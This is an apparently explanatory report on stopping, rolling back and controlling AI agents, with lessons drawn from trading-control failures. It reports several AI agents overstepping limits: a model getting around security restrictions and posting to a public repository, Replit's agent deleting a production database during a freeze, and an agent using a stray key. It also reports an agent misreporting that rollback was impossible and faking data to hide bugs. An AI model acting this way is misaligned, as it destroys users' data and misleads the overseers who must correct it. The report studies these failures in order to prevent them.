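The order of the first two steps can change. If the agent has found a stray key, as one did at PocketOS, blocking the gateway does not stop it, so revocation comes first. One command can start both steps together, so the person on duty doesn't have to work out which case applies.

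Sub-agents are easy to miss because each may run on a different server with its own key. Every action should therefore carry an identifier for the original task, much as an order must be traceable to an algorithm and a trader. The gateway can then block every agent working on that task by blocking one identifier. Someone also has to keep a list of any sub-agent keys that bypass the gateway.

Some actions may still be in progress when an agent is stopped. If the agent sends 20 refunds a minute and the provider takes 30 seconds to confirm each, about ten refunds will be unconfirmed at that point, and some of them may have gone through. Staff should look up each one by its request identifier and mark it as paid, rejected or still unknown. Resending the unknown refunds could pay customers twice, and telling those customers they will receive nothing could be wrong.

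Stopping an agent can erase its records. Many companies run each agent in a temporary environment, which the system deletes when the agent ends, along with the agent's files and recent history. Hemingway recommends keeping audit trails that nobody can alter and quarantining the stopped agent. In practice, quarantine means disconnecting the environment from the network and saving a copy of it. The copy may hold customers' personal data, so companies should also limit access to it.

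Hemingway also recommends that controls "fail closed". If the gateway cannot read the setting that controls whether the agent may run, it refuses all calls. Otherwise, a fault that overloads the company's systems could also disable the switch. But failing closed means that an outage in one small database can stop every agent in the company. This is acceptable for agents that can make payments or delete data, but an agent that only summarises documents could be allowed to continue.

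### Who may stop it and who may restart it

Many people should be able to stop an agent, but only a few should be able to restart it. A mistaken stop usually costs much less than a late one. Suppose a mistaken stop costs the shop $500 in staff time and delayed refunds, and it takes ten minutes to find out whether an alarm is real. A runaway agent that pays out $4,000 a minute would cost $40,000 in that time. Stopping the agent before investigating is cheaper on average if the chance of a real fault exceeds 500 ÷ 40,000, or 1.25%. If a cap limits the loss to $5,000, the chance has to exceed 10%, and a well-designed alarm should still meet that threshold.

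A shop's customer service staff should be able to stop its AI agent without asking a manager when they see several strange refunds. The shop has to accept some false alarms and should not punish the people who raise them. If mistaken stops become common, the shop can let staff pause only one kind of action, such as refunds, and let a smaller group stop the agent entirely.

Trading rules extend the power to stop trading beyond the trading desk, though not to everyone. Under RTS 6, compliance staff must have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. The independent risk function must not report to the trader whose algorithm it monitors. This is useful because the trader may lose money or face awkward questions after a stop.

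Restarting requires more care than stopping. The PRA expects a person to restart trading after a kill switch has operated, and the firm must name those who have the authority to do so. For the shop, the person who restarts the agent should be neither the one who released the change nor someone under pressure to clear the queue. That person should know whether the cause has been found, whether it could still affect the version about to start, and whether every action in flight has been accounted for.

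If the cause remains unknown but the company still needs the agent, it can restart the agent with less authority. OpenAI halted internal access to a long-running model that had tried to get around security restrictions, according to Benzinga's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards*. In one case, OpenAI had told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the model also submitted them to a public code repository. OpenAI later restored limited access with new safeguards that monitor such systems. The shop could similarly let the agent draft refunds for staff to approve, at first for a few customers.

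### Shared responsibility in teams of agents

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, and may expect one of them to notice if another goes wrong. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested how well this works by giving the same software task either to one agent or to a team of one project manager and eight coders. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model.

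In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. In a test with 28 sepsis patients, the team's program would miss about 16 or 17 more cases. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 36 for Opus 4.7, but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1.

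Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of this gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data and, when they found harmful results, less likely to try to fix them. Across the models, the single agent scored 24 points above the team. Once the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points.

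Code review did not close the gap, whether agents reviewed one another's work, each coder had a dedicated reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system did not close it either, and a group chat helped only some models. The best results came from having the manager write a document setting out what safety required and making one coder the safety lead, with the authority to change any file. The safety lead alone helped most models in the sepsis task but was less dependable in a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Opus 4.6 remained about 8 points below the single agent in that second task, even with both measures.

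The explanation is less certain than the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the agents' behaviour with access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels. It did have to support them with quotations. In the news task, the three behaviours consistently accounted for part of the gap only with Opus 4.7. The study covered only Claude models, and the agents were building software, so none had to stop a live system.

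A company should not assume that several agents that can all see a problem will deal with it. Similarly, nobody at Goldman objected to lifting the circuit breakers. If a team of agents runs a shop's refunds, one agent should be assigned to compare the team's total payments with the complaints received, and it should be able to trigger the stop. A named person should have the same responsibility, because a fault in the model the agents share could affect the monitoring agent too.

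### Rehearsing the stop

Like any code that rarely runs, a kill switch needs regular tests. The PRA expects firms to test theirs periodically and to measure how fast the procedure works. RTS 6 requires an annual test of the arrangements for shutting down and resuming trading. Firms must also test their emergency contacts, including those for outside trading hours, and check that their controls can handle twice the highest message volume of the previous six months.

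The shop can run a drill with a copy of its agent that has its own key and can refund only test orders. Someone sets the copy to issue 20 one-cent refunds a minute, without telling the person on duty when the drill will begin. The team records when the alert arrives, when the person presses the switch, and when the payment provider receives the last refund. The team should take that last time from the provider's records, because the gateway's log would miss a refund that bypassed the gateway.

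The copy used in the drill should have a sub-agent, a scheduled job and several requests in progress, since a drill with one idle agent will nearly always succeed. Afterwards, staff should try the revoked key to confirm that it fails, wait to see that the scheduled job does not run when due, and account for every unconfirmed refund. They should then practise the restart, including refusing a restart request from someone without the authority to make it.

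At least one drill should take place at night. If the shop assumed a stop would take 15 minutes but it takes 25 at 3 a.m., its exposure at $4,000 a minute without a cap is $100,000 instead of $60,000. The shop can then lower the night-time limits or let the software stop the agent automatically.

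## Reversing a faulty release and its effects

Once a faulty system has stopped, its owner has to restore working software, often by a rollback to an earlier version, and separately repair the effects of the faulty version. A shop can restore last week's refund agent in minutes, but customers whom the faulty version wrongly paid will still have the money.

### Why the old version may no longer be safe

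A release often changes messages and stored data as well as code. Rolling back only the code leaves the old version processing messages and data meant for the new one, as happened when Knight's staff removed the new router code but left the flag on incoming orders.

Suppose the shop's old harness has two refund statuses, paid and unpaid, and pays every unpaid refund. A new version adds a third status, "awaiting review". When the new version develops a fault, 200 refunds averaging $40 are waiting for staff to review them. If the team simply restores the old harness, it will treat all 200 as unpaid and send out $8,000 that nobody approved.

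A safer order of work is:

1. Stop the agent and hold its queue, so that the search for the cause costs time but no more money.
2. Find out what the release changed besides the code. The team may not know the full cause yet, but it must know whether the old version can handle what the new one has written.
3. Restore a combination of code, data and settings that the team has tested together.
4. Verify the version on every server and run a few tasks on test orders.
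5. Restart with a small share of customers, as for a new release.

Many engineers would rather roll back first and diagnose later, because customers are waiting. That is reasonable if the team did most of the diagnosis before the release. The team can have the new version write some test data, then check whether the old version works with that data. If the old version fails, the team knows in advance that it can't rely on a rollback and will have to keep the agent off while it repairs the new version. A hurried repair can introduce another fault.

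### What to restore together

An agent's state is spread over more places than a router's. DAPLab's *StateFork* (2026) reports that after a few steps, an agent's state extends beyond database tables into the wider computing environment. It also introduces two open-source tools from Columbia University for copying and restoring such environments. To reverse a faulty release, the team has to restore at least six parts to versions that work together.

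| Part | What can go wrong if the team leaves it alone | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | The old prompt steers a model that nobody tested it with. | Request the exact earlier version, and check before the release that the provider will keep it available. |
| **Prompt** | The agent asks for actions that the old tools handle differently. | Restore the complete text that reached the model. |
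| **Tools** | A familiar name now starts a different function. | Restore the descriptions and the code behind them together. |
| **Memory** | The agent follows notes that the faulty version saved. | Set aside notes written since the release. |
| **Cached sessions** | A resumed conversation brings back the faulty instructions. | Close the session and start again from the customer's message. |
| **Permissions** | The old version keeps authority that only the new one needed. | Restore the narrower permissions with new keys, never with revoked ones. |

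If the team returns the agent's memory to Monday's state, the agent also loses its notes of the refunds it paid on Tuesday and may pay them again. The team should therefore keep the record of completed actions outside the rollback, and the harness should check that record before every payment.

Replit, whose AI agent builds apps from plain-English instructions, saves a project's files, settings, conversation, agent memory and database contents in one checkpoint, according to its *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*. Soto (2025) explains in *Replit App History* that checkpoints include the data because old code may not work if the database's structure has since changed.

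A Replit rollback never changes the production database, which holds the app's live data. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the user has to restore that database separately, roll the code back to the matching checkpoint and publish the app again. The company's two guides differ on whether a rollback includes the development database by default, so a user should read the list of affected items before confirming.

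### Which of Knight's trades the exchange cancelled

A broker cannot reverse a trade itself, but it can ask the exchange to cancel one that is "clearly erroneous". The exchange judges this by how far the price was from a reference price, regardless of whether the broker meant to trade.

On the New York Stock Exchange, the reference price was normally the last sale before the disputed trades, according to rule text filed with the SEC. A trade qualified as clearly erroneous if its price differed from the reference price by at least 10% for shares priced up to $25, or 5% for those above $25 and up to $50, according to a notice republished by Justia (2011). The test was stricter for events involving many securities. CODA Markets' *Clearly Erroneous Trade Policy*, from another trading venue, gives the same two thresholds but requires a 30% difference when an event involves twenty or more securities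 within five minutes.

Exchanges had little room to make exceptions. They had chosen to cancel only trades at least 60% away from the reference price in the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. Traders found the process unclear, and the exchanges then proposed to reduce their own discretion, as explained in the Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; BATS Exchange, Inc.; NASDAQ OMX BX, Inc* (2010).

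Knight's error involved 154 stocks. The New York Stock Exchange reviewed trades in 140 and cancelled some in only six, according to reports collected in HPPR's *Sharp Swings In Stocks Renew Concerns About Computer Trading* (2012). Its notice to traders covered trades between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% away from that day's opening price. For Quicksilver Resources, the exchange cancelled trades at or above $5.91, according to Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange*. That cutoff implies an opening price of about $4.55, so a purchase at $5.90 would have stood despite being almost 30% above the opening price.

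The notice did not give the number of cancelled trades, but they were in only six of the 154 stocks (about 4%), and even in those six the less extreme trades stood. Knight faced the stricter test because the error had spread so widely. The 10% threshold might have helped it considerably more, since its trading had moved the price by more than 10% in 37 stocks.

Knight wanted to cancel more trades, but the SEC kept to the rules, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Better Markets' *Please Tell the Regulators* (2012). Knight's chief executive, Tom Joyce, objected, telling a conference, "If it was an error, you should be able to fix an error," quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital CEO expects new rules to avoid trading glitches* (2012).

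Joyce's argument leaves out the investors who traded with Knight. Suppose an investor sold Knight 1,000 shares at $23, and the price then fell back to $20. Cancelling the sale would return the shares and cost the investor $3,000, through no fault of their own. Investors also need to know quickly which trades stand, because they may already have spent the money or made other trades that depend on it. The Chicago Fed criticised exchanges for adding to this uncertainty by the way they applied their policies in the Knight incident.

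### Why Goldman recovered more

Many of Goldman's erroneous options trades in 2013 did not stand, partly because its router had priced every order at $1, whatever the option was worth. Carrier Management (2013) reported that exchanges typically cancel trades at prices wildly out of range but are less certain to cancel those nearer the current quotes. Knight's router moved prices over 45 minutes, so many of its trades were probably priced close to the ones just before them.

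Options exchanges also had different rules. The Federal Register's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The NASDAQ Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2013), published two weeks before Goldman's error, describes the rules of Nasdaq's options market. Nasdaq officials compared a disputed trade with the option's theoretical price, an estimate of what the option should have cost. If the trade was an obvious error and at least one party was not a member of the exchange, Nasdaq cancelled it unless both parties agreed on a new price within 30 minutes. If both were members, Nasdaq changed the price unless they agreed on something else within ten minutes.

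Other options exchanges had similar but not identical rules, and they handled the erroneous trades differently. LaCapra and Frankel report in *Goldman losses from options glitch in tens of millions* that NYSE Euronext's two options markets cancelled most of the erroneous contracts, while the International Securities Exchange changed the price of most of the trades it reviewed.

Correcting a trade's price does not erase the whole loss for the firm that made the mistake. Nasdaq added a penalty for the largest errors, which it classed as catastrophic. If a firm sold an option worth $8 for $1, the corrected price would be $5, so the firm would still lose $3 a share, or $300 on a standard 100-share contract.

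The correction can also hurt the other party badly. In an example from the Nasdaq filing, a customer with $50,000 buys options for $25,000, and a correction the next day raises the bill to $68,000. Nasdaq changed its rule so that customers like this could have the trade cancelled instead. But cancellation was the expensive outcome for the firms that had traded with Goldman, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Themis Trading.

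Neither Knight nor Goldman could reverse its own trades. The outcome depended on the exchanges' rules, the prices and, for some options trades, the other party's consent. It also depended on speed, because a trader on Nasdaq's options market had only 20 minutes to request an ordinary review. A shop has no exchange to appeal to if its agent overpays customers, so before a release it should assume that it will recover none of the money.

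### What Replit's agent got wrong about recovery

In July 2025 the investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent to build an app for SaaStr, a community for software businesses. He had declared a freeze on changes and repeated it eleven times in capital letters, but the agent deleted the app's production database, which held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding* explains that development and production shared a database, and that the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty.

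The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried one anyway and wrote on 18 July, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," in a post reproduced in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered the data manually, while a Fast Company article excerpted in Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit with the recovery.

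SaaStr wrote that the agent had "lied", but missing information could also explain the false answer. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the agent lacked access to the right internal documents, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. Lemkin could have checked the answer in Replit's public quick-start guide, which stated that a rollback also reversed database changes, as The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* pointed out.

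Soto wrote two months earlier that the database service behind Replit typically kept up to seven days of history. If Lemkin had believed the agent for too long, the data could have become unrecoverable. A person who has lost data should therefore read the provider's documentation or call its support staff at once, whatever the agent reports.

A successful restore can also bring back bad data. The day before he announced the recovery, Lemkin had complained that the agent was hiding bugs by creating fake data. Anyone who restores a database has to find out when the errors began, which may be well before the deletion.

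Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones and giving the agent access to its documentation. The separation is more valuable because it doesn't depend on what the agent knows or how well it follows instructions.

### Restorable, compensable and permanent actions

An action is restorable if the company can return the affected data or settings to their earlier state. It is compensable if the company can only offset it with a second action, usually at some cost. It is permanent if the company cannot remove the main harm.

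| Agent's action | Class | Possible repair | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes a price on the shop's website | Restorable | Put back the saved price. | Orders placed at the wrong price |
| Deletes customer records that the shop has backed up | Restorable | Restore the backup. | The loss of later changes |
| Refunds too much | Compensable | Ask the customer to repay it. | Refunds that customers keep |
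| Orders the wrong stock | Compensable | Cancel or return the order. | Fees and delay |
| Buys the wrong shares | Compensable | Sell them at the market price. | Any loss on the sale |
| Emails personal data to a stranger | Permanent | Ask for deletion and warn the person concerned. | The stranger's knowledge |
| Deletes the only copy of a file | Permanent | Recreate what people can remember. | The rest of the file |

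Whether an action's effects are restorable or only compensable depends on preparation as well as on the action. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes an October 2026 incident in which an AI agent reportedly deleted the finished edit of a Swedish television series. A working backup would have made the deletion restorable, but the backup system had failed. The loss was still compensable because the raw footage survived, and the producers had to cut the whole season again from it. The broadcaster, TV4, blamed "the human factor" rather than AI. Both could have contributed, since somebody had given the agent access to the production server.

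Whether an action can be reversed also depends on time. A deletion becomes permanent when the last backup containing the data expires, and a supplier may cancel an order without charge only until it ships. A team should therefore classify each action by how long its staff would realistically take to notice a mistake.

### A deletion four hours after the last backup

Suppose the shop backs up its database at midnight, 6 a.m., noon and 6 p.m. At 4 p.m. the agent deletes the customer records. Staff stop it at 4:15, confirm by 4:45 that the noon backup is complete, and finish restoring it at 5:45. They check the restored data, then restart the agent for a few customers at 6:15.

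The restored database is missing everything the shop recorded between noon and 4 p.m. If the shop receives 2,400 damage reports and pays 600 refunds a day, both spread evenly, the gap covers 400 reports and 100 refunds. At an average of $40 per refund, the shop has already paid out $4,000 that the database doesn't show. About 225 more reports arrive between the deletion and the restart and wait in the queue.

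Staff can recover much of the missing data from records held elsewhere. The payment provider has a list of the 100 refunds, and the customers' emails are still on the mail server. Staff should enter the refunds before they restart the agent, because the restored database shows those customers as not yet refunded. Request identifiers may prevent a second refund, but only if the provider still has them on record.

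If a deletion is equally likely at any time, it erases an average of three hours of changes when backups run every six hours, and six hours at worst. Hourly backups would reduce the average to 30 minutes. Some databases also keep a continuous history of changes. By default, Replit lets users return a production database to any second in the past seven days, so the shop could restore the database as it was at 3:59:59 and lose almost nothing.

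That method has two risks. After a restore, the user can go further back but not forward again, so choosing the wrong time can destroy good data. Replit lets users view the old data first without changing the live data, but if someone has replaced the database's credentials, users may no longer be able to view the history from before the replacement. Replacing credentials is a sensible response to a runaway agent, so the team should find out in a drill whether it can still inspect the history afterwards.

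### Backups the agent cannot reach

A backup protects the shop from its agent only if the agent cannot delete or alter it. If one key controls both the database and its backups, a single mistake can destroy both. Leaving the backup tool off the agent's list of tools isn't enough, because an agent may find a stray key, as one did at PocketOS.

The shop should keep at least one full backup in a separate account, with credentials that never appear on any computer the agent can use. The backup program can be allowed to add copies but not to change or delete them, and the storage service can refuse all deletions for a fixed period. That period must be longer than the shop might take to notice a fault. If the shop backs up its data every six hours and keeps only the last four backups, an error that goes unnoticed for two days will be in every copy.

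The agent must not control the backup settings either. On Replit, a user with the right access can shorten the backup history or turn it off, and lengthening it later does not bring back what has expired. Restoring is also destructive, because it replaces live data. An agent that overreacts to a small error, or follows a malicious instruction, could restore last week's database and wipe out a week of orders. The agent can suggest a restore, but a person should choose the time and carry it out.

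The shop should also practise restoring its data once a month. Staff can load the latest backup into an empty database, time the restore, and compare the number of customers and the most recent refund with those in the live system. A monthly check could have revealed the failed backup of the television series while the finished edit still existed.

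## Who controls access to markets, and who controls it for agents

Nobody outside the shop checks whether its agent can reach its backups, or whether the agent has any limits at all. Trading firms have less freedom because an investor normally reaches a stock exchange through a broker, and both the broker and the exchange can refuse an order. Regulators can therefore enforce a control by making the broker or the exchange run it, even if the investor is careless.

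### The end of unfiltered access

Each order carries an identifier that belongs to a broker, and the broker is legally responsible for all trading under that identifier. By 2010, some brokers were lending their identifiers to customers such as hedge funds, which then sent orders to the exchange, bypassing the broker's systems. This arrangement, called sponsored access, saved time and hid the customer's strategy from the broker. Traders called it unfiltered or "naked" access if nobody checked the orders before they reached the exchange.

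The SEC worried that a broker offering naked access might not know what its customers were trading, and that some brokers relied on customers' assurances that they had their own checks. It gave the example of a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault goes undetected for two minutes, the program can send 120,000 orders worth $720 million, and the broker is responsible for all of them.

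Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, requires checks on every order before it reaches the exchange. As a result, unfiltered access "has effectively been prohibited", according to FINRA's *Market Access*. Paragraph (d) of the rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), puts the checks under the "direct and exclusive control" of the broker with market access. For example, only the broker's staff may raise a customer's limit during the day. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks would be "policing itself".

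A broker may buy its checking software or use the exchange's, but the supplier must be independent of the customer, and the broker cannot just take the supplier's word that the software works. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that a broker cannot hand control of the checks to another broker simply because the two belong to the same group.

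Several brokers objected that an order often passes through more than one broker, and that repeating the checks at each would be wasteful. The SEC placed the duty on the broker that sends the order to the exchange. That broker can assign some checks, such as surveillance for manipulation, by written contract to another registered broker that knows the customer better. It cannot assign the limits on credit, price and order size, and it remains responsible for the checks it assigns.

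The rule was already in force when Knight's router failed in August 2012. It gave the SEC grounds to punish Knight afterwards, but it could not guarantee that Knight had connected its limits to the router.

### Limits and kill switches at the exchange

Exchanges add a second layer of checks that applies to every order, whichever broker sent it. For futures markets, FIA recommends that exchanges also offer "cancel-on-disconnect", which tries to cancel a firm's waiting orders if its connection fails. FIA wants firms to be able to decline this service, because cancelling orders can increase their risk.

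Some exchanges also provide a kill switch. A broker needs it for customers who connect directly to the exchange, since their orders do not pass through the broker's own systems. FIA says the switch should affect only the customer in question, and that a trader who also has access to it should not be able to reverse the broker's decision. A company that runs an AI agent could likewise ensure that neither the agent nor its user can undo a stop ordered by someone responsible for risk.

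FIA is optimistic in suggesting that a kill switch may be redundant if traders, brokers and exchanges all have adequate checks. Citigroup and Everbright had each set checks too high or left them unconnected, and discovered this only once the orders were on the market.

### Brokers that admit customers' agents

An AI agent that trades shares must go through the same gatekeepers as any other program. Robinhood (2026) opened its platform to customers' own agents on 27 May, and Roberts reports that eToro and Public also let customers connect them. Outside agents use Robinhood through a fixed set of tools. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* lists ten, including tools to simulate an order and return warnings, place an order, and cancel it. At first, agents could only buy shares and sell those they had bought. Finder reports that Robinhood has since added options and cryptocurrency, but that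 agents still cannot transfer cryptocurrency out of the account.

The tools limit what an agent can do more firmly than any prompt could, but they limit what it can see much less. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, an outside agent can trade only in its dedicated account but can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts. By contrast, an agent using Robinhood's credit card for agents gets a separate virtual card with a spending limit that only the customer controls, and by default it cannot see the main card number or other account information.

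Robinhood says that it does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" outside agents, that customers are responsible for their trades, and that such trading may be hard to stop in real time. These statements do not exempt the agents' orders from Rule 15c3-5, which applies whether a person or a computer generates an order. If Robinhood passes an order to a second broker that sends it to an exchange, the second broker must run the rule's checks. But SEC staff say that the second broker's credit limit applies to its client, which here would be Robinhood as a whole. Robinhood is therefore probably the last firm in the chain that can apply a limit to one customer's agent.

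The rule also protects the broker and the market more than it protects the customer. Suppose a customer puts $5,000 in the agent's account, and the agent misreads an instruction and spends it all on one falling stock. Each order is small, close to the market price and fully paid for, so the broker's checks would not reject it. The customer has to rely on the account's settings. Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says customers review each trade unless they turn approvals off.

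Since September, Robinhood has also offered its own agents, which run on models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a contract for employees who tested an early version, gives some details of how they work, though customers' terms may differ. In the test, Robinhood logged every prompt, output and action, so it could see far more than it can with an outside agent. Employees could schedule tasks as often as once a minute, or 390 times in a normal six-and-a-half-hour trading day, and each run could place several trades. Disabling the agent stopped new orders but, unlike a trading kill switch, did not cancel those Robinhood had already received.

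When the broker offers its own agent, it also supplies the tools and the checks. The SEC's rule deals with customers who police themselves, and this arrangement raises a similar concern because the broker polices itself. Its financial incentives are mixed. Trading firms pay Robinhood for the chance to execute its customers' orders, and The Information reports that they may pay less for agents' orders than for people's, or more if the agents are easy to predict. Either way, Robinhood would lose business if its agents ruined customers.

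The law on responsibility is unsettled. According to Roberts, Robinhood holds that hosting an agent is not financial advice and that following the agent's suggestions is like following a friend's. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that US lawmakers asked the SEC in July about the safety of agentic trading.

### Orders that are harmful only together

*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (Aldridge and Krawciw, 2026) cites the flash crash of May 2010 as evidence that automated systems can each behave as designed and still destabilise a market together. A firm's own limits cannot prevent this, because they count only that firm's orders. An exchange can pause trading in one security, and a market-wide halt pauses trading in all of them. Nobody needs to know the cause for a halt to work, but it comes only after prices have moved. FIA wants exchanges to interrupt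 trading sparingly, since prices also move sharply for good reasons.

In her speech of 30 June 2026, Breeden applied this concern to AI agents. She said that agents responding in similar ways to the same prompts or triggers could amplify volatility in stressed markets, especially if their objectives had drifted. She said research could explore whether markets need safeguards similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading if faulty models caused a meltdown. She also said that relying on a human in the loop for all agent actions was "unlikely to be realistic", and that more sophisticated rules on accountability might be needed.

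There is some experimental evidence that models do act alike. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, gave seven language models the same 64 trading scenarios. For each model, they removed the part of its trades explained by the gap between a share's price and its true value, and measured how far the remaining parts moved together. If these remainders have variance σ² and average correlation ρ, the variance of their average across *N* agents is:

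**(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²**

Only the first term shrinks as the number of agents grows. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, which implies a correlation of about 0.48. The variance for 100 such agents would be about 0.0101, compared with 0.0002 if they acted independently.

More capable models were more alike, but models from the same company were not detectably more alike than models from different companies. If that holds in live trading, letting customers choose between OpenAI and Anthropic will do little to spread the risk. The evidence is limited, though. The scenarios also varied price trends and analysts' views, so some of the correlation may reflect sensible reactions to the same news. The 21 pairs came from only seven models, so the link with capability is less certain than the paper's statistics suggest.

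Acting alike can also help a market. When Ross and colleagues put language models into a simulated market with accurate information, the price stayed closer to the true value as the models' share of trading rose. But when they showed every agent eight comments a round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error reached five to seven times the baseline with only language models trading. This was a severe test, because each market used copies of a single model and nobody contradicted the false comments. A broker's checks would have flagged little, since no single agent had to place an unusual order.

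In simulations by the ECB, the euro area's central bank, investors based on language models and investors that learned by trial and error withdrew from a fund at different rates under the same economic conditions. A regulator trying to predict a rush to sell may therefore need to know which kinds of AI the investors are using.

*Project Logos* (2026) should provide more evidence. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, announced the project in June with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. The project will compare portfolio managers based on language models with managers that follow fixed rules, and look for conditions that make their decisions more or less correlated. According to its leaflet, the project will produce a proof-of-concept report, but no findings on herding appear to be public yet.

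An exchange can halt all trading in a stock without knowing who sent the orders, but a kill switch that stopped only AI agents' orders would need a reliable label on each one. A broker could label the orders that arrive through its agent tools, but it would miss trades that an agent chooses and a customer types in by hand.

### Who could refuse an agent's other actions

Outside trading, several companies can refuse some of an agent's actions, but none is in quite the same position as a broker. The table shows what each company would normally see and why it might or might not act.

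| Company | What it can see | What it can refuse | Its incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model provider** | The text sent to the model and the calls the model requests | A response, or all service to a customer | It earns more as agents do more, but a public failure harms its reputation. |
| **Deploying company** | The agent's purpose, instructions, records and results | Any call that passes through its gateway | It bears many of the losses, but it also gains from fast, cheap work. |
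| **Cloud or database host** | The command, the credential and the data affected | A command, or its immediate effect | Customers expect it to obey commands, but may leave after a disaster. |
| **Payment network** | The amount, payer and recipient | A payment | It earns fees on payments, but disputes and fraud cost money. |
| **Broker** | The order, the account and its positions | An order, before it reaches the market | It earns money from trading, but answers for the orders it sends to an exchange. |

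The model provider can see activity across more companies than anyone else, but it may not be allowed to use that information. In Robinhood's employee test, Anthropic received testers' prompts, holdings and order histories, and its contract allowed it to use them only to provide the service. A provider that wanted to check whether agents at several brokers were all selling the same stock might need each broker's permission. The provider has no role when a company runs an open model on its own computers.

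The deploying company knows best what an action is for. It also has a legal reason to take care. Aldridge and Krawciw discuss a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada liable for what its chatbot told a customer. But a company that sets and enforces its own agent's limits is policing itself, much like a hedge fund with naked access. Its mistakes can also hurt people who never agreed to the risk, such as the customer whose address goes to a stranger.

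A host or payment network knows less about the customer's intentions, but its controls are harder to bypass. Railway could not tell whether PocketOS wanted its database deleted, but it could have delayed the deletion, and it now delays such deletions. If the shop's payment provider enforced the $5,000 hourly cap, it would stop a runaway agent even if the shop's own gateway failed. The provider would have to prevent the agent's key from being used to change the cap.

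In one task, the shop's agent may read a complaint through the mail provider, change a record at the database host and send a refund through the payment network. Each service sees only its own step, which may look normal. If the agent has confused two customers, only the shop, and perhaps the model provider, has enough information to notice.

### Whether agent platforms should have a broker's duties

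The case for giving these companies legal duties starts from the SEC's reasoning in 2010. Customers had promised to check their own orders, but some did not, and the losses could have fallen on brokers and the wider market. The SEC made the firm that could already refuse an order responsible for doing so, rather than trying to inspect every trading program. Supporters of similar duties for agents can argue that payment providers, hosts and platforms are also able to refuse requests, and that many of their customers will never build adequate checks. The gateway that Erik P proposed to the Financial Stability Board is one way for these companies to refuse a request.

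British regulators have moved a little in this direction. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, Rathi (2026) said as head of the FCA that financial firms must map and govern their dependence on model providers, and that the UK's regime for overseeing critical suppliers to finance was becoming "more important than ever". He also warned of risks that no single firm or regulator can fully see. But neither he nor Breeden proposed requiring model providers to approve each action.

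Critics of such duties argue, with good reason, that some agent actions will bypass any single checkpoint lawmakers choose. A share order has to reach an exchange or another trading venue, whereas an agent can act through email, a browser or code on the company's own server. Requiring checks at every service would also block some legitimate work. If a task uses five services and each wrongly refuses 1% of legitimate requests, about 4.9% of legitimate tasks will fail, assuming the errors are independent. The brokers who complained about duplicate checks in 2010 made a milder version of this objection.

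The other objection is that if agents can pay or trade only through approved platforms, the platforms can set the fees, demand access to customers' data and favour their own agents. Robinhood, for example, admits outside agents and also offers its own. Breeden warned of "walled gardens" in payments, where AI firms and payment systems each develop separate protocols. Rathi said that the FCA's role was not to protect incumbents. Large platforms also have an advantage over new ones because they can spread the cost of compliance over millions of customers.

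These objections are strong against a general duty on model providers to judge every action, because providers would have to read a great deal of private text and would still miss many actions. They are weaker against narrow duties on companies whose services an action must pass through. A rule could require payment providers to offer a cap that the agent cannot change, and database hosts to delay permanent deletions by default. Neither would need to see the agent's prompts or know which model it runs on, so a platform could apply the same terms to outside agents as to its own. Each company's duty would cover only harm it can recognise from the request it receives. The deploying company would remain responsible for wrong refunds below the cap and emails sent to the wrong person.

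## Approving a release and testing the controls

A legal duty to have controls does not ensure that they work. Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule, had applied to Knight Capital for just over a year when its router ran out of control on 1 August 2012. Knight had reviewed its controls under the rule, and its chief executive had signed a certificate about them that March. Neither the reviews nor the certificate revealed that the router had no working limit on how much it could trade.

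### How Knight reviewed its controls

Knight's compliance department began its first assessment before the rule took effect on 14 July 2011. According to the SEC, staff mostly listed Knight's existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended, and concluded that Knight complied. This method can't find a missing control because it checks only the controls that exist. To find one, staff would have had to ask what each component might do wrong and look for a control that would stop it. For the router, they would have found only PMON, the risk monitor, which could not reject an order.

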